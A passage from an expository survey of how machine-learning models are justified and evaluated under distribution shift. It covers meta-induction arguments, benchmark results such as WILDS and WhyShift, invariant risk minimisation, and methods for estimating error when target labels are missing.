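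The bound holds for every possible sequence of events, including one chosen by an adversary. It requires predictions that can be averaged, and the loss from an averaged prediction must never exceed the average of the separate losses, which is true of absolute and squared error. If every answer must be yes or no, an adversary can defeat any such strategy the same way it defeats the copier, unless the user introduces randomness or uses a group of forecasters.

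Sterkenburg describes a variant in which it is easy to see how a guarantee can hold without any assumption about the events. Ten methods give probabilities, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. The strategy starts with equal weights and updates them by Bayes's rule, so the probability it gives to a whole sequence is the average of the ten methods' probabilities. An average of ten non-negative numbers is at least a tenth of the largest, so the strategy's total loss can exceed the best method's by at most ln 10 ≈ 2.3, however long the sequence.

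In Spelda and Stritecky's application, the candidates are ways of building a model, including the training principle, the data and the settings, and success means that a target setting turned out to resemble the test data. They recommend recording these successes and failures on public leaderboards, and suggest that existing leaderboards already come close to meta-induction, which seems too generous. A user who adopts the model at the top of a leaderboard is copying the leader, which is the version without a guarantee. And if each round is a deployment, 100 rounds would require somebody to score all ten candidates in each of 100 deployments, and even then the gap could be as large as 0.27. Spelda and Stritecky acknowledge that records of deployments are hard to obtain.

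### Late, substitute and missing scores

The bound limits how far the strategy can fall behind the best method in the pool, but that method may be poor. If the best of ten methods has a success rate of 0.55 on yes-or-no questions after 10,000 rounds, the strategy is guaranteed a success rate of about 0.52. Answering "50%" every time would score 0.50 under absolute error. Spelda and Stritecky accept this and write of following "arbitrarily unreliable methods".

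They also argue, more surprisingly, that the strategy remains optimal in the long run when the ground truth is inaccessible or unstable. They say delays increase the short-run losses, but the strategy eventually does as well as the best method, as long as people keep the records public and up to date.

This is correct for a fixed delay, but "eventually" can be a long time. Suppose a hospital makes one prediction of five-year survival every day. A simple way to handle the delay is to run 1,826 copies of the strategy in rotation, one for each day of the five years, so that each copy learns its last result just before its next turn. The usual bound then applies to each copy. With ten methods, guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.27 takes 100 turns per copy, or 500 years. Making more predictions a day doesn't shorten the wait, because the number of copies grows in proportion. In practice, the weights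 might settle on a good model much sooner if survival patterns change little from decade to decade, but that relies on the kind of uniformity assumption the guarantee was supposed to make unnecessary.

Scores may also come from substitutes for the truth, such as simulated data. The strategy then approaches whichever method does best on the substitute. Suppose two models have success rates of 0.8 and 0.7 on the substitute, but their true rates are 0.6 and 0.9. As in the weather example, after 10,000 rounds the strategy gives the truly better model less than one ten-billionth of the weight, and more data shrinks that weight further. If every success rate on the substitute, including the strategy's own, is within e of the true rate, then the strategy's true rate trails the best one by at most the usual bound plus 2e, but estimating e requires true labels.

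If no scores ever arrive, all the weights stay equal and the strategy always predicts the unweighted average. No other strategy could do better in the worst case. Suppose one method always predicts 1, the other always predicts 0, and the strategy's predictions average p. The strategy loses an average of 1 − p per round if every event is a 1, and p if every event is a 0. In at least one of these cases, it does worse than a perfect method by at least half a point per round on average, however many rounds there are.

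So the claim of long-run optimality fails here, unless "optimal" means optimal relative to an empty record. Spelda and Stritecky concede part of this, writing that where the truth is out of reach, success records matter less and people rely on their "acquaintance with the present". For an astronomer reconstructing an image of a black hole, that means choosing the method that did best on local or simulated images. This choice leaves open the astronomer's original question of whether success on those images carries over to the black hole.

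Unstable ground truth causes a different difficulty when predictions influence events. The bound compares all the methods on the events that happened. If a lender follows a rule that favours applicants in Oxford shoes, applicants start wearing them, and every rival rule is then scored on those applicants. The bound still holds for that record, but it doesn't cover how well the lender would have done by following a rival rule from the start.

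### From meta-induction to ordinary induction

Meta-induction is useless if all the methods in its pool are bad, so Schurz adds another step to his argument. Scientific induction has so far been more successful than its rivals, so meta-induction gives it the most weight, and this is meant to justify relying on scientific induction. Most of the objections below are to this step.

Sterkenburg thinks the argument achieves a lot but needs strong conditions. Optimality is always relative to a pool, so it justifies a choice only if the pool fairly represents what the user could have done. He adds that the justification should also hold when new methods arrive, a problem he leaves for later work. Schurz points to versions of the theorem for growing pools. The formula suggests that even then the gap shrinks only if ln m grows more slowly than n, so it would not shrink if the pool doubled every round.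 Real pools of models presumably grow more slowly than that. Even so, a guarantee about the models in a pool cannot help if the new setting needs a model that nobody has built.

Because scientific induction is notoriously hard to define, Sterkenburg treats science as a single method that competes with horoscopes and the forecasts of demagogues. He then needs the premise that science has done so much better than these rivals that it has nearly all the weight in the average. A lead alone is not enough, because a method with ten times the weight of each of 40 rivals has only 20% of the total, and the rivals together could pull the average far from that method's prediction.

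Sterkenburg says that treating science as a family of methods would complicate his argument without changing its essence. But the differences within that family matter to someone choosing between machine-learning models. All the candidates are products of science, so knowing that science outperforms astrology doesn't help with the choice, and the best model may be only slightly better than the next.

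Sterkenburg allows that if science does have nearly all the weight, people are justified in following its prediction for now, but even this is open to doubt. A coin toss may happen to agree with a careful weather forecast, but that does not make tossing a coin a justified way to forecast the weather. One method's justification passes to another only if the two agree for the right reason. The meta-inductive strategy succeeds by borrowing from successful methods such as scientific induction. When scientific induction succeeds, it does so because the world has regularities, not because it resembles the meta-inductive strategy.

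Schurz avoids some of this difficulty with the principle that someone forced to act as if one of the available sets of probabilities were right should adopt the set that meta-induction recommends. This justifies believing the weighted average itself, so no justification has to be transferred from one method to another. But the principle applies only to people who have to act, such as a doctor who must either treat a patient or not, and doesn't cover an astronomer who can decline to publish an image. Schurz adds that the best available method for yes-or-no predictions may be barely better than guessing. A sensible person would then still use it when necessary but suspend judgement about whether its predictions are true.

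Bakshi raises two further problems. The first is that nobody can check the track record of induction without a way to identify inductive methods. Schurz and Paul Thorn have proposed using Norton's material theory to identify them. Bakshi replies that Norton's standard conflicts with judging methods by their track record, since Curie's inference was good by Norton's standard when inferences of that kind had no outstanding record. This problem matters less for machine-learning models, because a model is a definite program and anyone can tell which record belongs to it.

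The other problem, indetermination, is more serious for them. For any method, there is another that has made the same predictions until now but will differ in the next round, another that will differ in the round after that, and so on. These are called Goodman methods, after the philosopher Nelson Goodman. They all have the same score as the original method, and therefore the same weight, so the record gives no reason to favor induction, even for now. In *Hume's Problem Solved* (2019), Schurz excluded such methods because they are more complicated than ordinary ones. Bakshi objects that giving complicated methods zero weight assumes they won't turn out to be right, which is itself an inductive assumption.

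Schurz (2024) also replies that further predictions will expose deviant methods of this kind once they begin to deviate, and that devising new ones to fit every test soon becomes impractical. This reply works for deviations that occur while predictions are still being checked. But two models that agree on every labelled case and disagree about the target pose an everyday version of the same problem. If labels for the target never arrive, nothing will expose the wrong model.

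That paper is mainly a reply to Sterkenburg's objection that the justification holds only for now. If the objection means that later evidence could overturn the justification, Schurz agrees and says the same is true of any scientific theory. If it means that the justification covers only the next event, he thinks it is a real challenge. He responds by having the methods predict events at many different distances, from evidence in many different orders. These can include past events, provided nobody used them to design the methods.

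The pool must include a rule that projects observed frequencies, which will do well if the frequencies are stable. It must also include rules that always give a high probability to one particular outcome, which can reveal that the frequencies are unstable. Schurz concludes that people are justified in believing that the events are exchangeable if, in many such trials, the weighted probabilities come out nearly the same whatever the order of the evidence. The same procedure, applied to success rates, estimates how reliable each method is.

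This partly undercuts Spelda and Stritecky's conclusion that exchangeability has no non-circular justification in the hard cases. But Schurz's procedure needs scores at every step, and he limits the result to "predictively assessable" spans of time, in which somebody can check the predictions. He says a claim about the infinite future requires further principles, such as a preference for simpler laws or inference to the best explanation.

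In one of Schurz's examples, scientists infer temperatures hundreds of thousands of years ago from the oxygen isotopes in Greenland ice, using a relation they established on samples available today. Schurz denies that this is circular, because the relation between isotopes and temperature has its own track record. But that record comes from the present, so his argument depends on whether present-day evidence counts as a check on inferences about the distant past, which is the point in dispute.

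### Reliability, robustness and the validity of a benchmark

Other philosophers have kept reliability as the goal. Grote, Genin and Sullivan review their work in *Reliability in Machine Learning*. They describe research on robustness as experimental, with a good deal of trial and error. In the definition they adopt, a model is robust if its performance stays fairly stable under changes one can reasonably expect in the setting. The acceptable drop in performance depends on how serious the errors are.

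A model can be optimal without being reliable, and the reverse. If a clinic needs 95% accuracy and the best of ten models reaches 80%, that model is optimal but the clinic shouldn't use it. If three models reach 96%, 97% and 99%, all are reliable enough but only the last is optimal. A claim of robustness also assumes uniformity, but the assumption is limited and explicit, such as that accuracy will drop by no more than three points in hospitals with the same scanners. A manager can test this by looking for such a hospital where accuracy drops further.

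Computational reliabilism is the view that users may trust a model that has a history of producing correct outputs, even if they don't understand how it works. Its supporters look for four safeguards: verification and validation, tests under varied conditions, a history of successful and unsuccessful uses, and expert judgement. Grote and colleagues object that the last two depend on a field having settled standards of evidence, which machine-learning models often disrupt. Courts, for example, haven't settled how much a judge should rely on an algorithm's estimate of risk.

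A model's past accuracy can be established only if somebody knew the correct outputs, so this evidence is missing when the truth is out of reach. Without labels, experts can still judge a model's assumptions, and programmers can check its code. The philosopher Stefan Buijsman requires only that a process be reliable in circumstances similar to the actual ones. But someone has to choose how to measure similarity, and for a distant galaxy or a past climate it is hard to know which similarities matter.

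Freiesleben and Zezulka, who spelled out the three conditions for estimating expected performance from a test score, argue that the assumptions needed to rely on a score depend on the claim it is meant to support. They borrow the idea of construct validity from psychology, where researchers ask whether an intelligence test measures intelligence. On their account, a benchmark score by itself measures only a model's performance on a particular dataset and learning problem. Any broader conclusion needs further assumptions about the problem, the scoring rule and the distribution of the data. The 92% accuracy of the Martian terrain classifier may support a claim about its five classes. A claim that the classifier can find safe landing sites also requires that the classes capture what makes a landing safe, and that the scoring rule penalize an error over a boulder field more than confusing two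 kinds of sand.

The same approach helps to separate the claim that a model's score will stay the same in a new setting from the claim that the model will still be better than its rivals. The second can be true when the first is false, for instance if the new setting raises every model's error equally. But the second claim also needs evidence, because models' rankings can change. The classifier in the example of day and night photographs had an error of 7.5% in the test and 20% in use. A rival that errs on 8% of daytime photographs and 12% of night ones would do slightly worse in the test, with an error of 8.4%, but much better in use, with 10.4%.

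## Benchmark experiments with shifts found in real data

Anyone with labels from two settings can measure how far a model's score falls between them and whether the model still outperforms others. Several research groups have built benchmarks for this purpose. They gather labelled data from different hospitals, countries, cameras or years, train models on data from some of these settings, and hold out the rest as the target. Testing on the held-out data resembles using the model in a new hospital or a later year, except that the researchers have the labels to score every answer.

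### How far scores fall in a new place or year

*WILDS* (2020) collects ten datasets with shifts found in real data. In one, the task is to detect tumours in small patches of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals. With ordinary training (ERM), accuracy was 93.2% on new patches from the training hospitals and 70.3% on patches from outside those hospitals. Half the test patches contain a tumour, so guessing would reach 50%. Earlier work on similar data suggests that hospitals differ mainly in how they stain their slides.

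In another dataset, the task is to estimate household wealth from satellite images. Field surveys are expensive, so much of the developing world has no reliable measurements, and a model trained on surveyed countries might provide estimates for the others. The correlation between estimated and measured wealth was 0.60 when the training data included the test countries and 0.45 when it didn't.

Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Wild-Time*, split their data by date instead. They trained models to recognise the gender of American high-school students from yearbook portraits taken before 1970, then tested them on later portraits. They also trained models on hospital records from 2008 to 2013 to predict which patients would die in hospital, and tested them on later admissions. They scored the hospital models by AUC, which is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient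 who died than to one who survived (50% for guessing).

| Benchmark | Task and measure | Target | Score without the shift | Score on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WILDS | Tumours, accuracy | Other hospitals | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| WILDS | Wealth, correlation | Other countries | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| WILDS | Land use, accuracy in the worst region | 2016 and later | 48.6% | 32.3% |
| Wild-Time | Yearbook portraits, accuracy | After 1970 | 98.0% | 79.5% |
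| Wild-Time | Deaths in hospital, AUC | 2014 and later | 90.9% | 72.9% |
| Wild-Time | Land use, accuracy | 2016–2017 | 58.1% | 54.1% |

The land-use tasks in WILDS and Wild-Time draw on the same collection of satellite images, but the loss from shift is 16 points in WILDS and 4 in Wild-Time. The WILDS training images stop before 2013, and its score is for the region where the model did worst. The Wild-Time training images run to 2015, and its score is an average. The benchmarks also compute the unshifted score differently. The measured loss therefore depends heavily on these choices.

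Yao and colleagues put the average drop at 20%, but the scores they report for ordinary training with a fixed split date fall by an average of 11.5 points over six tasks, or about 15% of the starting score. The losses also don't always grow with time. On the yearbook portraits, models did better on photographs from 1991–1996 than on ones from 1981–1986, so a developer who extrapolated from the losses of the early 1980s would have been too pessimistic.

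These models are several years old, but newer ones also perform much worse under shift. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) reports tests of 17 robot policies, which are programs that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. On a standard set of simulated tabletop tasks, the policies succeeded 64% to 98% of the time. When the researchers changed something before a run, such as the position of an object or the camera, average success rates fell to between 34% and 71%. Changes during a run lowered success rates by 26.5 percentage points on average. In some cases, a policy made nearly the same movements after the researchers replaced its instruction with meaningless words. The researchers designed these shifts in a simulator, so the results show that current robot policies are fragile, but not how often such changes would occur in a real kitchen or warehouse.

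### Shift or harder cases

A lower score on the target data doesn't prove that shift caused the drop, because the target cases may be harder. In the WILDS wheat dataset, for example, models count heads of wheat in photographs of fields, and in some regions the plants grow so close together that any model would count less accurately.

Suppose a model trained in Europe scores 80% on European fields and 60% on North American ones, while a model trained partly on North American fields scores 68% on the North American ones. Then only 8 of the 20 points are lost because of training in the wrong place. WILDS prefers this kind of comparison, which changes only the training data and keeps the test cases fixed, and uses it for wheat, wealth and land use. The comparison requires many labelled target cases, so for the tumour patches WILDS compares two sets of hospitals instead. Some of the 23-point gap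 between them may be due to harder slides.

The benchmark's compilers left out a dataset of stops by the New York City police, where the task was to predict whether a person stopped on suspicion of having a weapon really had one. Models did much worse for some racial groups and some locations. Training on those groups or locations alone didn't help, so the compilers concluded that distribution shift was not the cause. They suspected that the data for those groups and locations was noisier, possibly because of biased policing.

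They also left out several shifts that caused only modest losses, including later dates and new product categories in Amazon reviews. Yao and colleagues likewise included a dataset only if performance dropped substantially. The two collections therefore show that shifts in real data can greatly reduce performance, but not how often they do, since a dataset with little or no drop was unlikely to be included.

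### Dividing the loss between inputs and labels

The remedy for a drop in performance depends on which kind of shift caused it. Reweighting can help if the mix of inputs has changed, but not if the same inputs now call for different answers. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) propose a way to divide the drop between these two kinds of shift.

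The difficulty is that old and new labels can only be compared on inputs that occur in both S and T. Cai and colleagues therefore define a shared distribution, C, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both:

p_C(x) ∝ p_S(x) · p_T(x) / (p_S(x) + p_T(x)).

Let r_S(x) be the model's average loss on input x with the source's label probabilities, and r_T(x) its average loss with the target's. The total change is then a sum of three differences:

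R_T(f) − R_S(f) = (E_C[r_S] − E_S[r_S]) + (E_C[r_T] − E_C[r_S]) + (E_T[r_T] − E_C[r_T]).

The middle bracket measures concept shift, because it changes the labels while holding the inputs fixed. The outer two change only the inputs. A large value on the left means that the target has more of the inputs the model already found hard in training, while one on the right points to inputs that were rare or absent in training.

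If both earlier changes to the day and night photographs happen together, the error rises from 7.5% to 27.2%. Night photographs go from 10% to 60% of the cases, and the correct label flips for a fifth of the daytime ones. The shared distribution is about 76% day and 24% night. Moving to that mix with the old labels raises the error to 10.9%, switching to the new labels raises it to 24.7%, and moving to the target's mix raises it to 27.2%. The changed labels account for about 14 of the 20 percentage points, or 70% of the increase in error.

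That percentage depends partly on the method. The flipped labels account for 16.2 points of the drop when measured with the original mix and 7.2 points with the new mix, so their share could be anything from 37% to 82%. Cai and colleagues tried other definitions of the shared distribution and their qualitative conclusions changed little, but a share of 55% is weaker evidence of what went wrong than a share of 90%.

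The method estimates the terms by training a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. Each case gets more weight the more it resembles cases from the other distribution. The calculation also needs enough labelled target cases to test a model, though not necessarily enough to train one, so it can't be done when the ground truth is inaccessible.

### One missing column

Cai and colleagues tried the method on US census data. A model that predicted whether people had jobs was right 70% of the time in West Virginia, where they trained it, and 61% in Maryland. The method attributed much of the loss to changed labels. They had deliberately created this shift by leaving education out of the inputs. People in Maryland tend to have more education, which affects employment, so people in the two states whose other inputs were identical had different chances of having a job. When they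 put education back and retrained on West Virginia alone, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

Whether a shift counts as covariate shift or concept shift can depend on which variables the dataset includes. Suppose that in each of two states, 80% of graduates and 50% of other people have jobs. If graduates make up 20% of one state and 50% of the other, the employment rates are 56% and 65%. With education in the data, this is covariate shift, because the chance of having a job given education is the same in both states. Without it, the same two states show concept shift.

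In another experiment, the training data overrepresented people up to the age of 25, most of whom are still in school and easy to classify. The method attributed the drop in accuracy to a shift in the inputs, and reweighting the training data raised accuracy on the general population from 69% to 80%. When the training data contained nobody over 25, reweighting could not make up for their absence, but collecting data from people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%.

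They also used the method to analyze DANN, a technique that makes source and target features look alike, on satellite images. DANN reduced the loss due to differences in the features, as intended, but the loss due to changes in how labels relate to features grew, and overall DANN did no better than ERM. The earlier example of cartoon cats and dogs illustrated the same danger. The researchers could detect it only because they had the target labels.

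### Tables and pictures

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, applied this method to five tabular datasets from the US census and traffic records. They call the resulting benchmark WhyShift. Changed labels accounted for over half the loss in 87% of the 169 source-target pairs with a loss of more than eight points (the paper's introduction gives 80%). The table shows seven of their examples. Its last column, R², is relevant below.

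| Data | Source and target | Loss in points | Share due to changed labels | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi trips | New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Income | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Moving home | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Road accidents | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
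| Public health insurance | 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income | Mostly younger to mostly older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

Changed labels dominate in all five geographic shifts. Changed inputs dominate in the shift over time and in the last row, which Liu and colleagues constructed by resampling Californians of different ages because strong covariate shift was scarce in their data.

They suspect that missing columns are the usual cause. A census record leaves out local prices, industries and politics, all of which affect a person's income. A photograph usually contains most of what a person needs to label it, so they expect the relation between inputs and labels to change less in pictures and text, unless the labelling is careless. They did not test this conjecture on images. It seems right for tumour slides, because staining changes a slide's colour but not whether it shows a tumour.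 It is less safe for hospital records, even long ones, because clinical procedures and label definitions change.

An average can also hide which people a shift affects most. If accuracy drops by 20 points for a tenth of patients and stays the same for everyone else, the average drops by only two. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) describes a procedure that splits the performance loss into a part due to changed inputs and a part due to changed outcomes, then looks for subgroups in which either part is large. An expert chooses in advance how large a subgroup and how large a loss would matter. Similarly, Liu and colleagues fitted one model to labels from California and another to labels from Puerto Rico, then used a small decision tree to find groups on whom the two models disagreed strongly. The tree picked out college-educated people in business and education jobs. A developer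 who can afford a few hundred new labels could start by collecting them for that group.

A newer type of tabular model has the same weakness. TabPFN v2 is a neural network pre-trained on many synthetic tables, and it can make predictions on a new table without further training. Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments*, compared it with six other models on data from WhyShift and another benchmark. TabPFN v2 lost a lot of accuracy under concept shift. They recommend it for small datasets with balanced classes under covariate shift, and older methods based on decision trees for general use. To follow this advice, a user needs to know which kind of shift to expect, and can't determine that from unlabelled target data.

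### Invariant risk minimisation

Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the search for relations that hold in every training environment, in 2019.

The model has two parts. Φ turns an input into features, and w turns the features into a prediction. IRM looks for the pair that minimises the total error over all environments e,

Σₑ Rₑ(w ∘ Φ),

on the condition that w is the best possible choice for those features in every environment separately. This is hard to compute, so in practice developers drop the condition and add a penalty to ordinary training:

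Σₑ [Rₑ(f) + κ · (dRₑ(v · f)/dv at v = 1)²].

The derivative shows whether the error in environment e would fall if all the model's outputs were a little more or less confident. If it would, the model isn't optimal in that environment, and the penalty grows. κ is the weight on the penalty.

The usual example is a classifier that has to tell cows from camels but learns to recognise grass instead. Suppose half the animals are cows. Guessing from the background is right 95% of the time in one environment and 75% in another, while guessing from the animal's shape is right 80% of the time in both because the pictures are blurry. If the model can use only one of these clues, ERM picks the background, which is right 85% of the time on average. On a beach, the background might be right only 10% of the time, and the model's accuracy would fall to the same level.

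Invariant risk minimization (IRM) compares the environments instead of pooling them. Given grass, the correct probability of "cow" is 95% in one environment and 75% in the other, so no single predicted probability is optimal in both. Given a cow's shape, the correct probability is 80% in both, so IRM keeps the shape. This works only if the loss scores probabilities. If the loss counted only right and wrong answers, "cow" would be the best prediction for grass in both environments, and IRM would not rule out grass.

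The example also shows that IRM needs labelled data from several environments, with a record of which environment each case came from. The misleading relation must vary between environments. If grass had predicted the label correctly 95% of the time in both, it would have looked as trustworthy as the shape, and more useful. There must also be a stable relation that still holds in the target.

Elan Rosenfeld and colleagues showed that these conditions are more demanding than the example suggests. In a linear model they studied, IRM can fail whenever there are at least as many misleading background features as training environments. Some combination of background features then looks equally reliable in every environment and gives a lower training error than the stable features alone, so IRM selects it. With ten background features, a developer would need at least eleven environments. For nonlinear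 models, they constructed a classifier that uses the stable features where nearly all the training data lie and the background everywhere else. Its IRM penalty is almost the same as that of a classifier that uses only the stable features. When the target data lie outside the region covered by training, which is the situation IRM was invented for, the constructed classifier fails much as ERM would.

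These methods have also done poorly in experiments. Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, two of IRM's inventors, built a benchmark called DomainBed to compare them on image datasets under equal conditions. They found that carefully tuned ERM did about as well as any of them, and that none beat it by more than about a point on average. Some of the earlier apparent progress had come from comparing well-tuned new methods with badly tuned ERM.

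On the tumour patches in WILDS, IRM scored 64.2% and ERM scored 70.3%, though repeated runs varied by more than that difference. The gap was clearer in identifying animals at new camera sites, where IRM scored 15.1 and ERM scored 31.0 on a scale that gives rare and common species equal weight. IRM scored this low even though the training data covered more than 200 cameras. It did better than ERM on only one of the nine datasets where the compilers tried both, a collection of online comments. They attribute this to having shown the model more comments from minority groups, not to IRM's penalty.

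Yao and colleagues adapted IRM to shifts over time by treating overlapping stretches of years as environments. This version beat ERM on two of six tasks. Its best result was in predicting hospital deaths, where its AUC was 76.2% and ERM's was 72.9%, but ERM's score varied by about nine points between runs. In classifying research papers by subject from their titles, its accuracy was 35.8%, compared with 45.9% for ERM.

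IRM's standing in 2025 and 2026 is less clear. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, has a section on robust and invariant training alongside its coverage of adaptation bounds and impossibility results. None of the seven models in the 2025 comparison by Cheng and colleagues uses IRM. So IRM is still a subject of theory, but the results from DomainBed, WILDS and Wild-Time give a developer little reason to expect it to beat well-tuned ERM on a new dataset.

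### Accuracy on the line

ERM's good showing would make sense if models that do better on the source also did better on the target. In 2021 John Miller and colleagues reported just such a pattern. When they plotted many models' accuracy on shifted data against their accuracy on ordinary test data, the points often lay close to a rising straight line. They called this "accuracy on the line". Where it holds, a test score is too optimistic as a forecast but still a sound way to choose between models. (Some methods for estimating error without labels build on it.)

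The R² column in the WhyShift table gives the share of the variation in target accuracy that a straight line explains. Liu and colleagues computed it from 22 algorithms, each with 200 settings. The line fits well in the two cases where changed inputs dominate and poorly in most of the others. For road accidents it explains almost none of the variation, so a developer who picked the best model in California would have learned very little about which model was best in Oregon.

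They conclude that the pattern holds under covariate shift and fails under concept shift. The table supports this only roughly. Of the five moves between places, taxi trips have the best fit, even though changed labels account for the whole loss there. The good fits also come from just two cases, one of them constructed.

A small calculation helps to explain the exceptions. Suppose there are two possible labels and a random fraction q of them flip. A model with error e then has an error of

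q + (1 − 2q) · e.

If a fifth of the labels flip at random, error rates of 5% and 10% become 23% and 26%, so the better model's lead shrinks from five points to three. If half flip, all models have the same error, and if more than half flip, the order reverses. Random concept shift can therefore greatly increase errors without changing the ranking. Real changes, however, tend to affect particular inputs, such as educated people in certain jobs, and a model that was unusually good on those inputs can drop several places.

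The robot policies' rankings also change. FastWAM succeeded in 97.8% of ordinary runs and π0.5, an older policy, in 93.3%. But π0.5 succeeded more often when changes came during the run (73.8% against 70.1%) or before it (66.7% against 55.9%).

In 2025 Olawale Salaudeen and colleagues argued that a benchmark meant to test whether a model relies on misleading clues should not show a strong positive correlation between source and target accuracy, and that most of the popular ones do. Suppose that in the cow example the background is still right 82% of the time in the target and the shape 80%. The classifier that uses grass is then more accurate in both the source and the target despite the shift, the points lie on a rising line, and IRM looks useless. If the background were right only 10% of the time in the target, the classifier that uses shape would be more accurate there.

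If they are right, ERM's success in DomainBed is weaker evidence against invariant methods than it seemed, but it still isn't evidence for them. IRM's theoretical failures remain, and if grass usually goes on predicting cows in practice, a developer who ignores it gives up accuracy to protect against the rare cases when it doesn't. How rare those cases are depends on the use. For example, a spammer who learns that a filter relies on some clue will remove it, and none of the shifts in these benchmarks came from an opponent.

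### Targets that nobody has labelled

Every target in WILDS, Wild-Time and WhyShift is a place or period with labels, usually collected using the same instruments and definitions as in the source. These shifts are therefore probably milder than those where labels can't be collected. For example, surveyors can't easily measure household wealth in a war zone, so countries without surveys may differ more from surveyed countries than surveyed countries differ from each other.

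The choice of datasets has the opposite effect, because the datasets in WILDS and Wild-Time were selected for large losses. The loss on a new target could therefore be larger or smaller than 23 points.

The experiments also give developers help they wouldn't have with a real unlabelled target. The WILDS compilers chose each model's settings using labelled data from another shifted source, such as a separate set of cameras, and found that this worked as well as or better than tuning on data like the training data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had found the reverse in DomainBed, which has fewer and more sharply different environments, such as cartoons and photographs. Tuning on a labelled shift may therefore help with an unlabelled one only if the two shifts are similar in kind.

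Researchers could test part of this by holding out the labelled countries that were hardest to survey and checking whether models' performance drops more there. If it does, the drop in unsurveyed countries is probably even larger, but researchers would still have to guess how much larger.

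## Experiments on estimating error when labels are missing, few or late

A developer who has only unlabelled inputs from the target can't measure how far a model's score has fallen, but can estimate it in several ways. Researchers test these methods on labelled targets by hiding the labels, estimating the model's error, and comparing the estimate with the true error.

### Counting unsure predictions

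Most classifiers attach a confidence score to each prediction. ATC, the method in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022), estimates error from these scores. Suppose a model's source error is 10%. The developer finds the confidence threshold below which 10% of source cases fall. ATC counts every case below that threshold as an error, so if 23% of target cases fall below it, the estimated target error is 23%.

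The threshold is set so that, on S, as many wrong predictions fall above it as correct ones fall below it. The estimate is accurate on T only if these two numbers are equal there too. Suppose 10% of source cases fall below the threshold, 4% are below it but right, and another 4% are above it but wrong. Then 60% of the cases below the threshold are wrong (6 out of every 10), as are 4.4% of those above it (4 out of every 90). If both rates stay the same on T, where 23% of cases fall below the threshold, the true error is 0.23 × 60% + 0.77 × 4.4% ≈ 17%, so the estimate of 23% is too high.

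Under pure concept shift, as in the earlier example of the flipped labels, the distribution of confidence scores does not change. Ten per cent of target cases therefore still fall below the threshold, so the estimated error stays at 10% whatever the true error is. The impossibility theorems imply that every method that uses only unlabelled inputs has the same weakness.

### Agreement between models

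If two models disagree on 30% of target cases, at least one of them is wrong each time, so their error rates add up to at least 30%. Agreement is weaker evidence, because two models can make the same mistake. Christina Baek and colleagues found in 2022 that where accuracy on the line holds, meaning that models' target accuracies plotted against their source accuracies fall close to a line, the rates at which pairs of neural networks agree fall on almost the same line. A developer can then fit the line to agreement rates, without target labels, but has to assume that the pattern holds for this target.

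Elan Rosenfeld and Saurabh Garg proposed a more cautious method, called Dis², in 2023. They train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the model on source inputs and disagree with it as much as possible on target inputs. If D is the rate at which the model f and the critic c disagree, then

R_T(f) ≤ R_S(f) + [D_T(f, c) − D_S(f, c)] + sampling allowance.

With 10,000 cases from each distribution and a 1% chance of failure, the allowance is about 3.4 percentage points. If the source error is 10% and the critic disagrees with the model on 2% of source cases and 17% of target cases, the upper bound on target error is 10% + 15% + 3.4% = 28.4%. The bound assumes that one labelling rule is correct on both source and target, and that the gap between the critic's two disagreement rates is at least as large as the gap for the correct labelling.

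Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, point out that where source and target inputs look alike, training pushes the critic to both agree and disagree with the model on the same kind of input. The critic then disagrees more than it needs to, which makes the bound too loose. They train another classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, and give less weight to disagreement on target inputs that could have come from the source. This adds the assumption that, where source and target overlap, the model's error is no higher on the target than on the source, which concept shift can violate.

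The experiments tested the methods on ten image datasets and one dataset of online comments. The table gives results for models trained without trying to make source and target features similar.

| Method | Average error of the estimate, in points | Share of estimates that did not overstate accuracy | Average overstatement, where there was one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.9 | 10% | 11.9 |
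| ATC | 6.6 | 29% | 8.2 |
| Dis² | 15.3 | 99% | 1.7 |
| ODD | 11.9 | 93% | 2.9 |

ATC's estimates were the closest on average, but they overstated accuracy 71% of the time, whereas an unbiased estimate would do so about half the time. ODD's estimates were closer than those of Dis² and overstated accuracy in only about 7% of cases, although the sampling allowance was set for a failure rate of 1%. For networks trained to make source and target features look alike, the share of estimates that did not overstate accuracy dropped to 73%, and the average overstatement rose to 7.4 points. Such training can make features overlap by removing information that the model needed, as when cartoon cats match photographed dogs.

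These errors are large compared with those from even a small labelled sample. Whatever the shift, a developer with about 37 randomly chosen target labels could estimate the error rate to within 6.6 points on average, which matches ATC. If the true error rate is 20%, about 23 labels are enough.

### Matching averages

Amoukou, Albini and colleagues (2026), in *Entropic Projection Alignment*, return to importance weighting but don't try to recover the full ratio of target to source frequencies. Their method, EPA, chooses weights that make selected averages of the source data equal to those of the target while changing the source distribution as little as possible. The weight of source case i is proportional to

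exp(ξ · Φ(xᵢ)),

where Φ(x) lists the quantities to match and ξ is a set of numbers that the algorithm solves for. If the only quantity is the share of night photographs, this gives the same weights as before, 0.44 for day and 6 for night.

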